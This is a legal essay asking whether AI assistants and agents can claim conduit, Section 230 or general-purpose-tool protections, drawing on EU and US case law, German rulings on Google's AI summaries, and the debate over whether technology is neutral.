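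Neither list of conditions prohibits reading the traffic. Under Article 7, a provider that searches for illegal content voluntarily, diligently and in good faith does not lose its protection just for doing so. Other laws, on wiretapping and the confidentiality of communications, limit what it may look at. The conduit rules therefore do little to support the claim that a neutral service *should not* police its users.

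They do support the claim that it *need not*. Article 8 prohibits governments from imposing a general obligation on conduits and other intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar ban in an older directive when Sabam, a Belgian copyright society, wanted the internet provider Scarlet to filter its customers' file sharing. The court rejected the filter, which would have had to examine all customers' communications, indefinitely and at Scarlet's expense. *Filtering for Copyright Enforcement in Europe after the Sabam cases* (Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2012) suggests that a filter covering only suspected uploaders may still be possible. Courts can also order even a protected conduit to stop a particular infringement.

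The Court of Justice also produced the best-known description of a neutral intermediary, one whose role is merely technical, automatic and passive. It did so in a 2010 case in which Louis Vuitton sued Google over advertisements that used its trademarks. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the court took this requirement from a recital that strictly covered only conduits and caching (temporary copying that speeds up delivery), and applied it to a hosting service, which stores what customers give it. An adviser to the court later expressed doubts about requiring this of hosts, but the description fits conduits well enough. The DSA's own recital refers to "merely technical and automatic processing" and omits "passive", but it denies protection to a provider whose "active role" gives it knowledge of the information or control over it.

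### Three AI services

Suppose Marta, who runs a small furniture business, uses three AI services. The first translates an email she has written to a supplier from Polish into English. The second is a chatbot, which she asks to write a firm email to the same supplier about a late delivery. The third is an agent, which she tells to find hotels that might buy her chairs and write to them. Assume that each service also sends the finished email, because a service that transmits nothing is not a conduit.

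| Condition | Translates her email | Drafts her email | Finds hotels and writes to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else starts the transmission | Meets it | Meets it | Arguable in the US, probably fails in the EU |
| Provider does not select the material | Meets it | Fails | Fails |
| Provider does not select the recipients | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |
| No lasting copies | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider |
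| Content is not modified | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The translator comes closest to an internet provider. Marta chose the supplier, started the transmission and decided what to say. But the model replaced every word, which is hard to reconcile with "without modification". The European allowance for technical manipulation might fit better, since a faithful translation arguably preserves the message, but the recital seems to cover changes such as splitting data into packets, after which the recipient gets exactly what the sender sent. If Marta writes that the supplier kept her deposit and the model translates this as a claim that he stole it, the libel came from the model.

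The chatbot does not qualify for protection under either law. Marta supplied a topic and a tone, and the model wrote the sentences. The model arguably modified nothing, since there was no original, but that weakens its case further because Section 512 protects the transmission of "material of the user's choosing", and Article 4 protects the transmission of information "provided by a recipient of the service". Much of the text the supplier reads was neither chosen nor provided by Marta.

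The agent also fails the condition on choosing recipients. The American exception for an "automatic response to the request of another person" would cover an instruction to write to everyone on Marta's customer list, but it is hard to stretch to an agent that searches the web, judges which hotels look promising and skips the rest. Marta directed the campaign as a whole, so the agent has a respectable argument on the first American condition. Europe's version is stricter because it simply requires that the provider not initiate the transmission, and the agent decided when to send each email. If Marta had written the text herself and the agent had only chosen the hotels, it would meet the two conditions about content but still fail the one about recipients.

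The storage condition is the only one that doesn't depend on how capable the service is. A provider that deletes everything after sending it could meet this condition in all three cases, but one that keeps Marta's chats for months probably could not.

A provider that fails these tests is not automatically liable. Section 512 expressly preserves other defences. Whether an internet provider is liable in the first place for its customers' infringement was a separate question, which went to the Supreme Court in *Cox v. Sony*. Hosts also have other protections with different conditions, including Section 230 in the United States.

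### "The model only transforms what it is given"

A defender's best reply is that running an AI model (engineers call this inference) is a utility, like electricity. The provider trains the model once and offers everyone the same model. The user supplies the input, and a computer performs a fixed calculation on it and returns the result. No employee chooses Marta's hotels or even knows that she sells chairs. On this view, the provider has selected nothing, and the process is as technical and automatic as the Court of Justice requires.

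The comparison with internet providers works well for a company that rents out computers on which customers run their own models. The DSA's recitals list cloud computing among the services that can qualify for protection, usually as hosting, and a company that supplies only processing power has little control over what a customer's model writes. The comparison also partly fits translation, transcription and spelling correction, where nearly everything that matters in the output was already in the input. A court or legislature could sensibly extend conduit protection to a faithful translator, perhaps except for harmful errors the translator introduced.

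It works much less well for drafting. Marta's request might contain fifteen words and the resulting email three hundred. The rest came from the model, which the provider trained and whose manner it adjusted. Drafting does transform her input, but so does anything else a computer does, including printing a novel whenever someone types "go".

Automation doesn't settle the matter either. The condition that content arrive unmodified also covers changes made by machine, and under the European recital either knowledge or control can count against a provider. A provider that never reads a conversation may lack knowledge of it, which was Sacks's point about developers, but still have considerable control over how its model responds.

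The comparison with electricity doesn't support the defender's argument here, because an electricity company doesn't transmit anybody's messages and so isn't a conduit under either statute. It avoids blame for a forger's printing press under the ordinary rules for people who supply useful things, which are the rules for toolmakers.

### The assistant is at the edge

The end-to-end argument does not support an AI provider's claim to be a conduit, because under that argument an assistant would not be part of the network. Drafting an email requires knowing what the user wants and whom she is addressing. The network does not have that information, so the job belongs to an application at the end, like the mail program or the web browser. The internet's designers could keep the network simple because they expected applications to be active and do the complicated work, including the checking.

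By the same reasoning, the assistant is a better place than the network to distinguish a firm letter from a threatening one, because it has the request and the context, while the network has only packets, which may be encrypted. Saltzer and colleagues were writing about lost data, not crime, so their argument doesn't prove that an assistant ought to check for harm. But the internet's design isn't a reason for the assistant not to check, either.

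Wu quotes Saltzer's later, more libertarian summary of the argument, "don't force any service, feature, or restriction on the customer". The defender can say that if the assistant is Marta's application, it should do what she wants, and a refusal the provider built in is the sort of restriction Saltzer had in mind. This is fair when Marta runs a model on her own computer and can replace or alter it, but weaker when she uses a model on the provider's machines. Even in Saltzer's version, the principle keeps the network from imposing restrictions on applications. It doesn't prevent an application's maker from deciding what the application will do, such as including a spam filter in a mail program.

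Saltzer and colleagues called their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and warned that the ends must be identified carefully. In a live telephone conversation the ends are two people, and a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. In a voicemail system the ends are different, and the best design is different too because the listener can't ask the speaker to repeat anything. When Marta's agent writes to a hotel, the manager who opens the email is also at an end of the network, and he did not choose the agent.

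## Section 230: immunity for what other people say

The conduit rules protect companies that carry customers' messages without interfering with them. Websites sort, trim, rank, recommend and delete what people post, but in the United States Section 230 still usually frees them from liability for that content. An AI provider that doesn't qualify as a conduit might therefore hope for the protection websites get. The main condition is that somebody else supplied the offending information, and people dispute whether an AI model's output ever meets it.

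### The penalty for moderating

Congress passed Section 230 because of two lawsuits in New York. In the first, *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the publisher of a news service sued CompuServe, an early online service, over a rival newsletter called Rumorville. An outside company wrote Rumorville, and CompuServe did not review it before subscribers could read it. The judge compared CompuServe to a bookshop or a library, which is liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know about it. CompuServe neither knew nor had reason to know, so it won.

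Prodigy, the service that Alexander Lunney later sued, was less lucky in 1995. An anonymous user had written on its Money Talk bulletin board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering. Prodigy marketed itself to families. It had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could remove messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, the trial judge concluded that a service with this much editorial control was a publisher, like a newspaper, and answerable for the post whether or not anyone there had noticed it. (The brokerage's founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

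After these rulings, a cautious lawyer would have advised an online service not to moderate at all. Two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, thought it was perverse to punish companies for trying to keep their services decent. Their amendment became Section 230, whose operative part is headed "Protection for 'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening of offensive material."

This history makes Section 230 awkward to cite in favour of assistants that never refuse. Congress wanted to make it safer for websites to police their users, though it did not require them to.

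### What the statute provides

Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied, so a website can leave a user's defamatory post up without being liable for it. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes or restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property, some privacy laws and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims.

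The AI cases depend almost entirely on who counts as an information content provider. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines this as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", two parties can both be responsible for the same sentence. For example, a company that helps a swindler write a false advertisement can be responsible for it even though the swindler is too.

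Section 230 doesn't require neutrality, so a website can delete every post that favours one political party and keep its immunity for the posts that remain. Lawyers and judges sometimes overlook this. In *Doe v. City of Warwick*, in August 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island considered a service that passes anonymous tips to the police, which somebody had used to send false tips about the plaintiff. He argued that the company could not be a publisher because it never reviewed or edited anything. The court agreed that his claims did not treat it as one, so it had no immunity. Eric Goldman, a law professor, objects in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) that Section 230 protects a decision to leave something up as much as a decision to take it down. *Stratton Oakmont* made the opposite mistake when it treated a service as a publisher because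 it moderated posts. If the Rhode Island ruling were right, the most passive services would have the least protection.

*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's advice to its clients, errs in the other direction by saying that Section 230 "turns on the neutrality of a tool". That phrase has a narrower role in the law, which comes from a case about finding a roommate.

### Helping to make content unlawful

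Courts at first read the immunity very broadly. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, and listed the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that AOL should at least be liable once it knew about the advertisements, as a bookshop would be. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court disagreed, partly because such liability would tend to make services delete whatever anyone complained about.

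So websites keep their immunity for content that other people supply even when they know about it. Section 230 is therefore more generous than the rules for telephone companies that knew about a bookmaker. Sacks would spare AI developers on the grounds that they can't know how people use their products, but that is not why websites have immunity.

In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website loses its Section 230 immunity if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content. The case concerned Roommates.com, which required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. It also asked what they would accept in a roommate, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Housing groups said that this broke the laws against discrimination. The court found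 that Roommates.com had lost its immunity for requiring the answers and filtering listings with them, but kept it for an open box where users could write whatever they liked.

The court contrasted the questionnaire with "neutral tools", such as an ordinary search engine that somebody uses to look for a white roommate. It also said a website is still immune if it shortens a user's libellous post or corrects its spelling, but is responsible for the libel if it removes the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork".

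A company that loses immunity can still win its case. Roommates.com won in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.

### When software recommends a post

For years, courts treated the software that chooses which posts each person sees on social media as a neutral tool. Crowell & Moring cite two decisions from 2019. In *Force v. Facebook*, the company was immune even though its algorithms had allegedly suggested Hamas material to users. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, a website was immune from liability for recommending groups and notifying people of replies, including replies that led a man to a dealer whose drugs killed him.

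*Anderson v. TikTok* broke with this in August 2024. TikTok's "For You" page had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. In July 2024, the Supreme Court had described a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that TikTok's selection was therefore its own speech, not information from somebody else, so Section 230 did not cover it. The judges suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video.

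In July 2025, a New York appeals court rejected this reasoning by three votes to two in *Patterson v. Meta*. The plaintiffs included relatives of people a white supremacist murdered in a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. They said social media companies had designed their services to be addictive and had fed him racist material. The majority held that recommending other people's posts is part of publishing them, so the companies were immune. It added that if the recommendations were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead.

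On the *Patterson* view, a platform wins whichever description the court adopts. An AI provider would like the same result. But the two courts disagreed about how posts were arranged, and everybody agreed that someone else had written them. A chatbot's answer is a harder case because its words may be new.

### The advertisements that Meta's software wrote

The most detailed American ruling on this concerns a share swindle. Criminals promoted the almost worthless shares of China Liberal Education Holdings so they could sell their own holdings at a profit. They advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram, and anyone who clicked was sent to a WhatsApp group where people urged them to buy. Some of the ads falsely used the name and face of Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026)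 describes one ad that promised daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. The victims sued Meta, which owns all three services.

The decision in *Bouck v. Meta* depended on three advertising tools, which Judge Richard Seeborg described in his March 24, 2026 opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the opinion.

- **Flexible Format** selected the images and other content for an ad, its layout, and where each user would see it, based on what Meta predicted would perform best.
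- **Dynamic Creative** took the advertiser's pictures, video, text and audio and recombined them into different versions for different viewers.
- **Advantage+ Creative** used generative AI to change the images, write new versions of the text for different audiences, and add buttons, such as a link to join a WhatsApp group.

The plaintiffs said the criminals had used these tools to produce at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ads. Meta answered that the tools were neutral and that the criminals had supplied everything false in the ads.

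Seeborg rejected that answer mainly because of Advantage+ Creative. When a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns", it produced ads with that phrase, but also ads that asked readers if they were tired of living paycheck to paycheck and offered steady weekly income from "our proven system". The journalist had not mentioned any such system. Seeborg accepted that the tool would never have produced such language without the swindlers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

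The word "proven" matters most in that example because it adds the false claim that the system works, which makes the ad fraudulent. Adding a slogan about living paycheck to paycheck would be closer to correcting someone's spelling, since the slogan is not false. The tool was not malfunctioning when it added "proven"; it was selecting words that would advance its user's goal, as a purely loyal assistant would.

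Seeborg was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so he had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The Reuters wording came from an experiment, and nobody had yet proved that Meta's software wrote the false statements in the ads these victims saw.

In *Forrest v. Meta*, the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over ads in which swindlers impersonated him to promote fake cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's tools determined what the finished ads looked like and optimised them to attract attention. In June 2024, another judge of Seeborg's court refused to dismiss the case because he thought Meta's role was a factual dispute to resolve later. Seeborg considered the *Bouck* allegations stronger because the software in that case had supposedly written text as well as improving an ad's appearance.

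The other comparison is with *Suddeth v. Meta*, which Seeborg decided on the same day. Financial advisers whose likenesses had appeared in similar ads complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. He dismissed the claim because the swindlers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements and Meta had only helped circulate them. The advisers amended their complaint, and on May 21 Meta asked him to dismiss it again, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026).

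#### What Meta knew

Overcoming the immunity only let the *Bouck* plaintiffs argue that Meta had aided the fraud, and for that they had to show that Meta knew about it. Meta said it didn't, because software had reviewed the ads. Seeborg found this "confounding". He reasoned that the ads were absurd on their face, and that a company that chooses to screen ads with software could not plead ignorance of the ads that got through. He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud earlier, when a swindler asked the tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns.

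Tushnet reasonably objects that this penalises Meta for having automated review instead of no review, much as a court penalised Prodigy for using screening software. Goldman complains, in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, that Seeborg hardly considered what it means for a machine to know something. But their objections apply better to knowledge gained from the review than to knowledge gained from the request. An AI provider could avoid the former by not reviewing anything, but it can't avoid receiving the request. If courts treat receipt by the model as knowledge by the company, Sacks's defence fails for every chatbot, though a trial judge's aside is weak support for such a large step.

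#### How the plaintiffs lost anyway

The victory lasted less than three months. On June 11 Seeborg dismissed the case under a 1998 federal statute that blocks most large state-law class actions over false statements made in connection with buying nationally traded securities. He reasoned that if Meta had helped create the false ads, the suit was about Meta's false statements to people who bought shares, and that if the statements had not affected their decision to buy, the claims failed on the merits. The argument that had overcome Section 230 therefore defeated the rest of the case. A second judge dismissed two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, on the same ground on July 17. The plaintiffs could in theory sue under federal securities law, but Technology & Marketing Law Blog rates their chances as poor.

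The March opinion is therefore one trial judge's view and doesn't bind other judges. Appellate rulings may take a long time. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling will burden small services as well as large ones. An AI company that loses on Section 230 at the start of a case could face years of litigation, or settle, before a higher court considers the question.

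### Google's summaries in Germany

German courts have examined more closely what makes an AI's words its provider's own, though they have no law like Section 230 to interpret. In the best-known decision, issued on May 28, 2026, a Munich court ruled for two publishers against Google. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary then began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, name changes and unexpected invoices for services, such as business listings, based on phone calls that had never taken place.

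In LG München I (2026), the court gave several reasons for treating the summary as Google's own statement. The program had generated the summary's wording and headings, and the summary included advice for victims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to the dubious companies named in the summary. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers.

German courts generally require search engines to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, and Google relied on that leniency. The court answered that search engines get this leniency because nobody could use the internet without them, whereas people can manage without AI summaries. Google also can't easily check whether a stranger's website is accurate, but it can check whether its summary matches the pages it cites. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue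 over the invented connections, because those connections had not appeared on any website.

That last reason applies less well to an American case like *Bouck*, where the victims could, at least in theory, sue the swindlers, but it applies fully when a chatbot invents an accusation that neither a source nor the user supplied.

The court ordered Google not to repeat the statements, on pain of a fine, but did not award damages. It did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers' lawyers had already complained in February, by email and then through Google's online form. A Hamburg court had explicitly ruled in September 2025 that the duty begins only then, according to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026). It treated an invented customer complaint as Google's own statement, but required the company to act only once the business concerned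 had shown that the statement was false.

Google maintains that its summaries "reflect" information already on the web, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. A Berlin court took much the same view on June 1, four days after the Munich decision, when it rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition claims over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). The judges thought that users understand such summaries as information from other websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

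Different facts explain some of the disagreement. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* points out that the Berlin summary accurately repeated what other sites said, while the Munich one invented a connection. In September 2026 a court in Aachen followed Munich in an emergency order, which Google can still challenge. When asked why a local doctor had left his post, Google's AI Mode had described real criminal proceedings that concerned a different man.

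Google announced an appeal in the Munich case and then reportedly settled. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that Germany's highest civil court may still rule on the issue, because a court in Hamm reached a similar result in May under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal.

### Is any AI output somebody else's information?

Defenders of immunity can point to the text of Section 230. It covers "access software providers," which it defines to include makers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "reorganize, or translate" it. This fairly describes what a language model does when a user asks for a summary. The model learned from text that other people wrote, and it produces nothing until a user prompts it.

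Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, add that a generative tool "functions the same way" whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. They argue that if a recommendation algorithm is neutral for that reason, a generative model should be neutral too. They also warn that a company treated as the *creator* of an ad can be liable for its false claims without any knowledge or intent, whereas someone accused of helping with false advertising is liable only if they knew about it.

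A service can lose its immunity even if it works the same way for every user. Roommates.com gave every user the same questionnaire, but it lost its immunity because the questions themselves contributed to the discrimination. Likewise, a program that adds "our proven system" to a swindler's ad has contributed that claim, even if it would add the same words to anyone's ad.

The appeal to training data would also excuse human writers, since everyone learned their words from other people. A columnist who libels a politician can't blame the books he learned from. Section 230 requires that somebody else provided the *information*, and nobody had provided the information that two Munich publishers ran a subscription trap.

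The statutory definition is the defender's best argument, but it only determines which services are eligible for immunity. Those services still have to show that the information came from someone else. On the other hand, it would be strange for Congress to name tools that digest content and then deny them protection whenever they do so. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content when it writes poetry or polemics. Cox and Wyden said the same year that their law does not cover what generative AI creates, though what legislators say decades later doesn't bind a court.

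The Technology & Marketing Law Blog interprets *Bouck* as drawing a similar line between output that repeats existing material word for word and output that is new. Much of what assistants write falls between the two.

If the chatbot quotes a customer's review that accuses the merchant of selling rotten oak, the accusation is the customer's, and the provider has a strong claim to immunity. If it faithfully paraphrases the review, the American rule about editing should lead to the same result, since the paraphrase adds nothing unlawful. The Munich court might well disagree. It held Google responsible even for complaints that may have appeared in customer reviews, because the summary had reworded them. If the chatbot confuses the merchant with a convicted fraudster of the same name, as happened to the doctor in Aachen, the false statement is new even though every fact in it came from a source.

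The same distinction applies to requests to write something. If Marta dictates that the merchant stole her deposit and asks the chatbot to make the letter more fluent, the libel is hers and the chatbot has edited it. If she asks for a post that will scare off his customers and the chatbot makes up the theft, the provider has contributed what makes the post unlawful.

The provider of an assistant that only transmitted or tidied its users' words could therefore claim much of a website's immunity. But people want assistants to supply what they haven't thought of themselves, and the provider may be liable for each useful addition. Even then, Section 230 would not require the provider to refuse Marta's second request, but would leave ordinary libel law to apply.

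### What an agent does besides speaking

All of this concerns liability for information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the law does not protect a company from liability for "activities unrelated to third-party content", and an AI agent does many things of that kind.

The Ninth Circuit distinguished publishing listings from handling transactions in a case about holiday rentals. Santa Monica prohibited rental websites from processing bookings for homes that the owners had not registered with the city. HomeAway and Airbnb invoked Section 230 because the listings came from the owners. The court ruled against them in 2019 because the city had asked them only to stop completing unlawful transactions, not to remove or check any listing. An agent that buys a banned chemical for its user also completes a transaction, and it wouldn't help the provider that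 another company wrote the product page.

Logging in to someone else's computer is not publishing either. In Techdirt's *negligence* archive, Mike Masnick describes an August 2026 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit held that, under the federal hacking law, a person rather than the AI agent does the "accessing". He observes that it is hard to work out which person. It could be the user who set the goal or the company that runs the agent, and Section 230 doesn't help decide which.

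Messages are the mixed case. If Marta's agent forwards a letter she wrote, its provider can argue that the content is hers. It can't argue this about letters the agent composed, and some wrongs don't depend on who wrote the message. If the agent writes to the timber merchant four hundred times after he has asked it to stop, he can complain about the number of messages, whatever their content.

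## General-purpose tools: when a maker answers for what buyers do

An AI provider whose assistant composes messages is not much like an internet provider, and Section 230 does little to protect one whose agent buys banned chemicals. Either provider can still argue that it makes a general-purpose tool, a product with many lawful uses whose maker does not choose what each buyer does with it. This comparison places fewer conditions on an AI provider than the others do. A conduit loses its protection if it changes the message, but Microsoft can add any number of functions to Excel without becoming a party to the money laundering in Sacks's example.

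Defenders of the comparison draw on a philosophical claim, that tools are neither good nor bad, and a legal rule, that selling a useful product does not by itself make the seller an accomplice. The courts that made the rule were asking what the seller intended, although people often justify it by saying that tools are neutral. Neutrality doesn't settle the question of intent, because someone selling a neutral tool can still have bad intentions.

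### Are tools neutral?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, defends the full claim that technological artifacts do not contain values at all. A Northeastern University page on computing ethics, which rejects this view, illustrates it with a pen. Someone can use a pen to write a novel or to stab an enemy in the hand, and on Pitt's view we should judge those acts but not the pen.

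Boaz Miller's 2021 paper *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs Pitt's argument in two premises. The first is that if artifacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could identify those values by examining the artifacts. The second is that we can't. Pitt imagines looking for the value in the blueprint of a low bridge. The height marked on it is only a distance, and the blueprint is full of other numbers that nobody calls values. He concludes that artifacts contain values only in the trivial sense that people made choices when designing them, as they do in everything else.

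In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner argued that the design of an object can settle a social question before anyone uses it. One of his examples was Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York for decades and built about two hundred low overpasses over the Long Island parkways. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. According to Winner, Moses wanted to keep out the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on buses, and the overpasses limited their access to a public beach.

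Historians have disputed this story, as Miller notes, but Winner's argument doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by one estimate 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. The growers who bought the machine didn't misuse it; they harvested tomatoes with it. Winner accepted that people can use tools well or badly, but thought that someone who asks only about uses will miss effects like these.

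He also made the stronger claim that a few technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular arrangement of power. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command under any kind of government.

Miller sides with Winner and proposes a test. An artifact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. For example, high bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it. If someone says the bars are also useful as armrests, Miller would have to reply that armrests don't need to be so high.

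His attack on Pitt's first premise is less convincing. He imagines a blind woman who admires great archers but could not recognise one. Other people could recognise one, so the example does not show that a value can be present where nobody could identify it. His answer to the charge of triviality is stronger. Moses's bridges kept stopping buses after public attitudes to race had changed, so Moses's choices were more durable than an ordinary decision.

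Whether tools are neutral doesn't decide what their makers owe. Pitt worries that people who deny neutrality will blame the machine for their own choices, but designers make choices too, and his view gives no reason to excuse them. Miller points out that weapons companies use the neutrality claim to avoid responsibility for what their products do. But if Winner is right, many ordinary products favour some uses over others, and no court could hold every maker liable for that.

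Miller thinks the dispute has at least one practical consequence. If every artifact is neutral, an engineer should weigh an artifact's likely good uses against its bad ones, but if some artifacts embody evil, she should not build those at all. His example is a gas chamber. A purely loyal assistant is nothing like a gas chamber, because most of what people ask of it is harmless. The worry is that it will help with anything, which is closer to a question about probable uses.

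In an essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, the philosopher John Danaher suggests that the idea that technology is neutral seems plausible because there has always been a human to praise or blame for what a technology does, but that it would be wrong if a technology had preferences of its own and acted on them.

### The video recorder and the file-sharing program

American courts have dealt with the same problem mostly in copyright cases. The most recent, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), builds on two earlier decisions.

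In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), film studios sued Sony because customers were using its Betamax home video recorder to record copyrighted television programmes. A lower court had held Sony liable after finding that infringement was the recorder's main use, or at least its most conspicuous one. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the Betamax was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. The test therefore depends on what a product can do, so a maker may pass it even if many of its customers break the law.

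The judges borrowed this test from patent law, which protects the seller of a "staple article of commerce", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). They also refused to hold Sony liable merely because it should have known that some buyers would copy illegally. On the evidence in the case, Sony's only contact with those buyers was at the moment of sale, so it could not have stopped a particular recording.

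Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast distributed free software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The software had lawful uses, but people mainly used it to exchange music and films without permission. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court added a second rule, that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. The distributor's clear statements or other active steps must show that purpose.

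Most of the evidence against the two companies concerned how they ran their businesses. They advertised to former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had got into legal trouble, and they earned more when people used the software more. They also did not try to filter out infringing files. The U.S. Supreme Court added that knowing about infringement would not have been enough to make them liable, and neither would ordinary customer support, such as technical help and updates. Failing to filter could not create liability by itself either, but it could strengthen other evidence of a bad purpose.

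An assistant that never refuses would easily pass the *Sony* test, because people use assistants for many lawful things. *Grokster* is a greater danger to its provider, depending on how the provider advertises. The slogan "It does what you ask" is probably safe. A campaign aimed at people whose requests other assistants have refused would look more like Grokster's pursuit of Napster's users, especially if the ads described those requests.

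### Terrorists' accounts and smuggled guns

Outside copyright, the usual charge against a supplier is aiding and abetting, which means deliberately helping someone else commit a wrong. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the suppliers in two recent cases involving this charge.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which an ISIS gunman killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their services to recruit and raise money, had not done enough to remove its accounts, and had recommended its posts to other users. The judges held that an aider and abettor has to participate consciously and culpably in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The companies' software had treated ISIS's posts like everyone else's, and the connection between their services and the attack was remote.

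In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gunmakers over the weapons drug cartels were using in Mexico. A federal statute protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over other people's crimes, but makes an exception for a company that knowingly breaks the laws on gun sales, which can include helping a dealer break them. Mexico therefore had to show that the makers had aided illegal sales. The judges had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the makers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any specific illegal sale that the makers had helped with, or shown that they favoured the dishonest dealers or even knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. The makers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers.

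These cases substantially protect a company that, like any large AI provider, offers the same product to everyone and knows only that some customers will abuse it. The protection is weaker when the help is specific. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gives the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will use it to shoot someone. A court could find that the giver intended to help with the shooting even if he hoped it would not happen.

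### A billion dollars and 163,148 notices

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other copyright owners used MarkMonitor, a tracking company, to find illegal file sharing and trace it to individual internet connections. In about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice. After further notices it suspended the connection until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber telephoned and heard a warning. After thirteen notices, subscribers faced permanent disconnection. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement during the period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The music companies produced messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and wanted to protect revenue instead. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement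 identified.

A jury in Virginia found Cox liable for its subscribers' infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. The appeals court sent the case back for a new calculation of damages, but agreed that Cox was culpable for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringers.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company either induced the infringement, as Grokster did, or provided a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to prevent it is not enough. Thomas traced this principle to a 1911 case about an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur*. The filmmaker lost because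 it had advertised the infringing use, but the judges remarked that "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" would not have made it liable.

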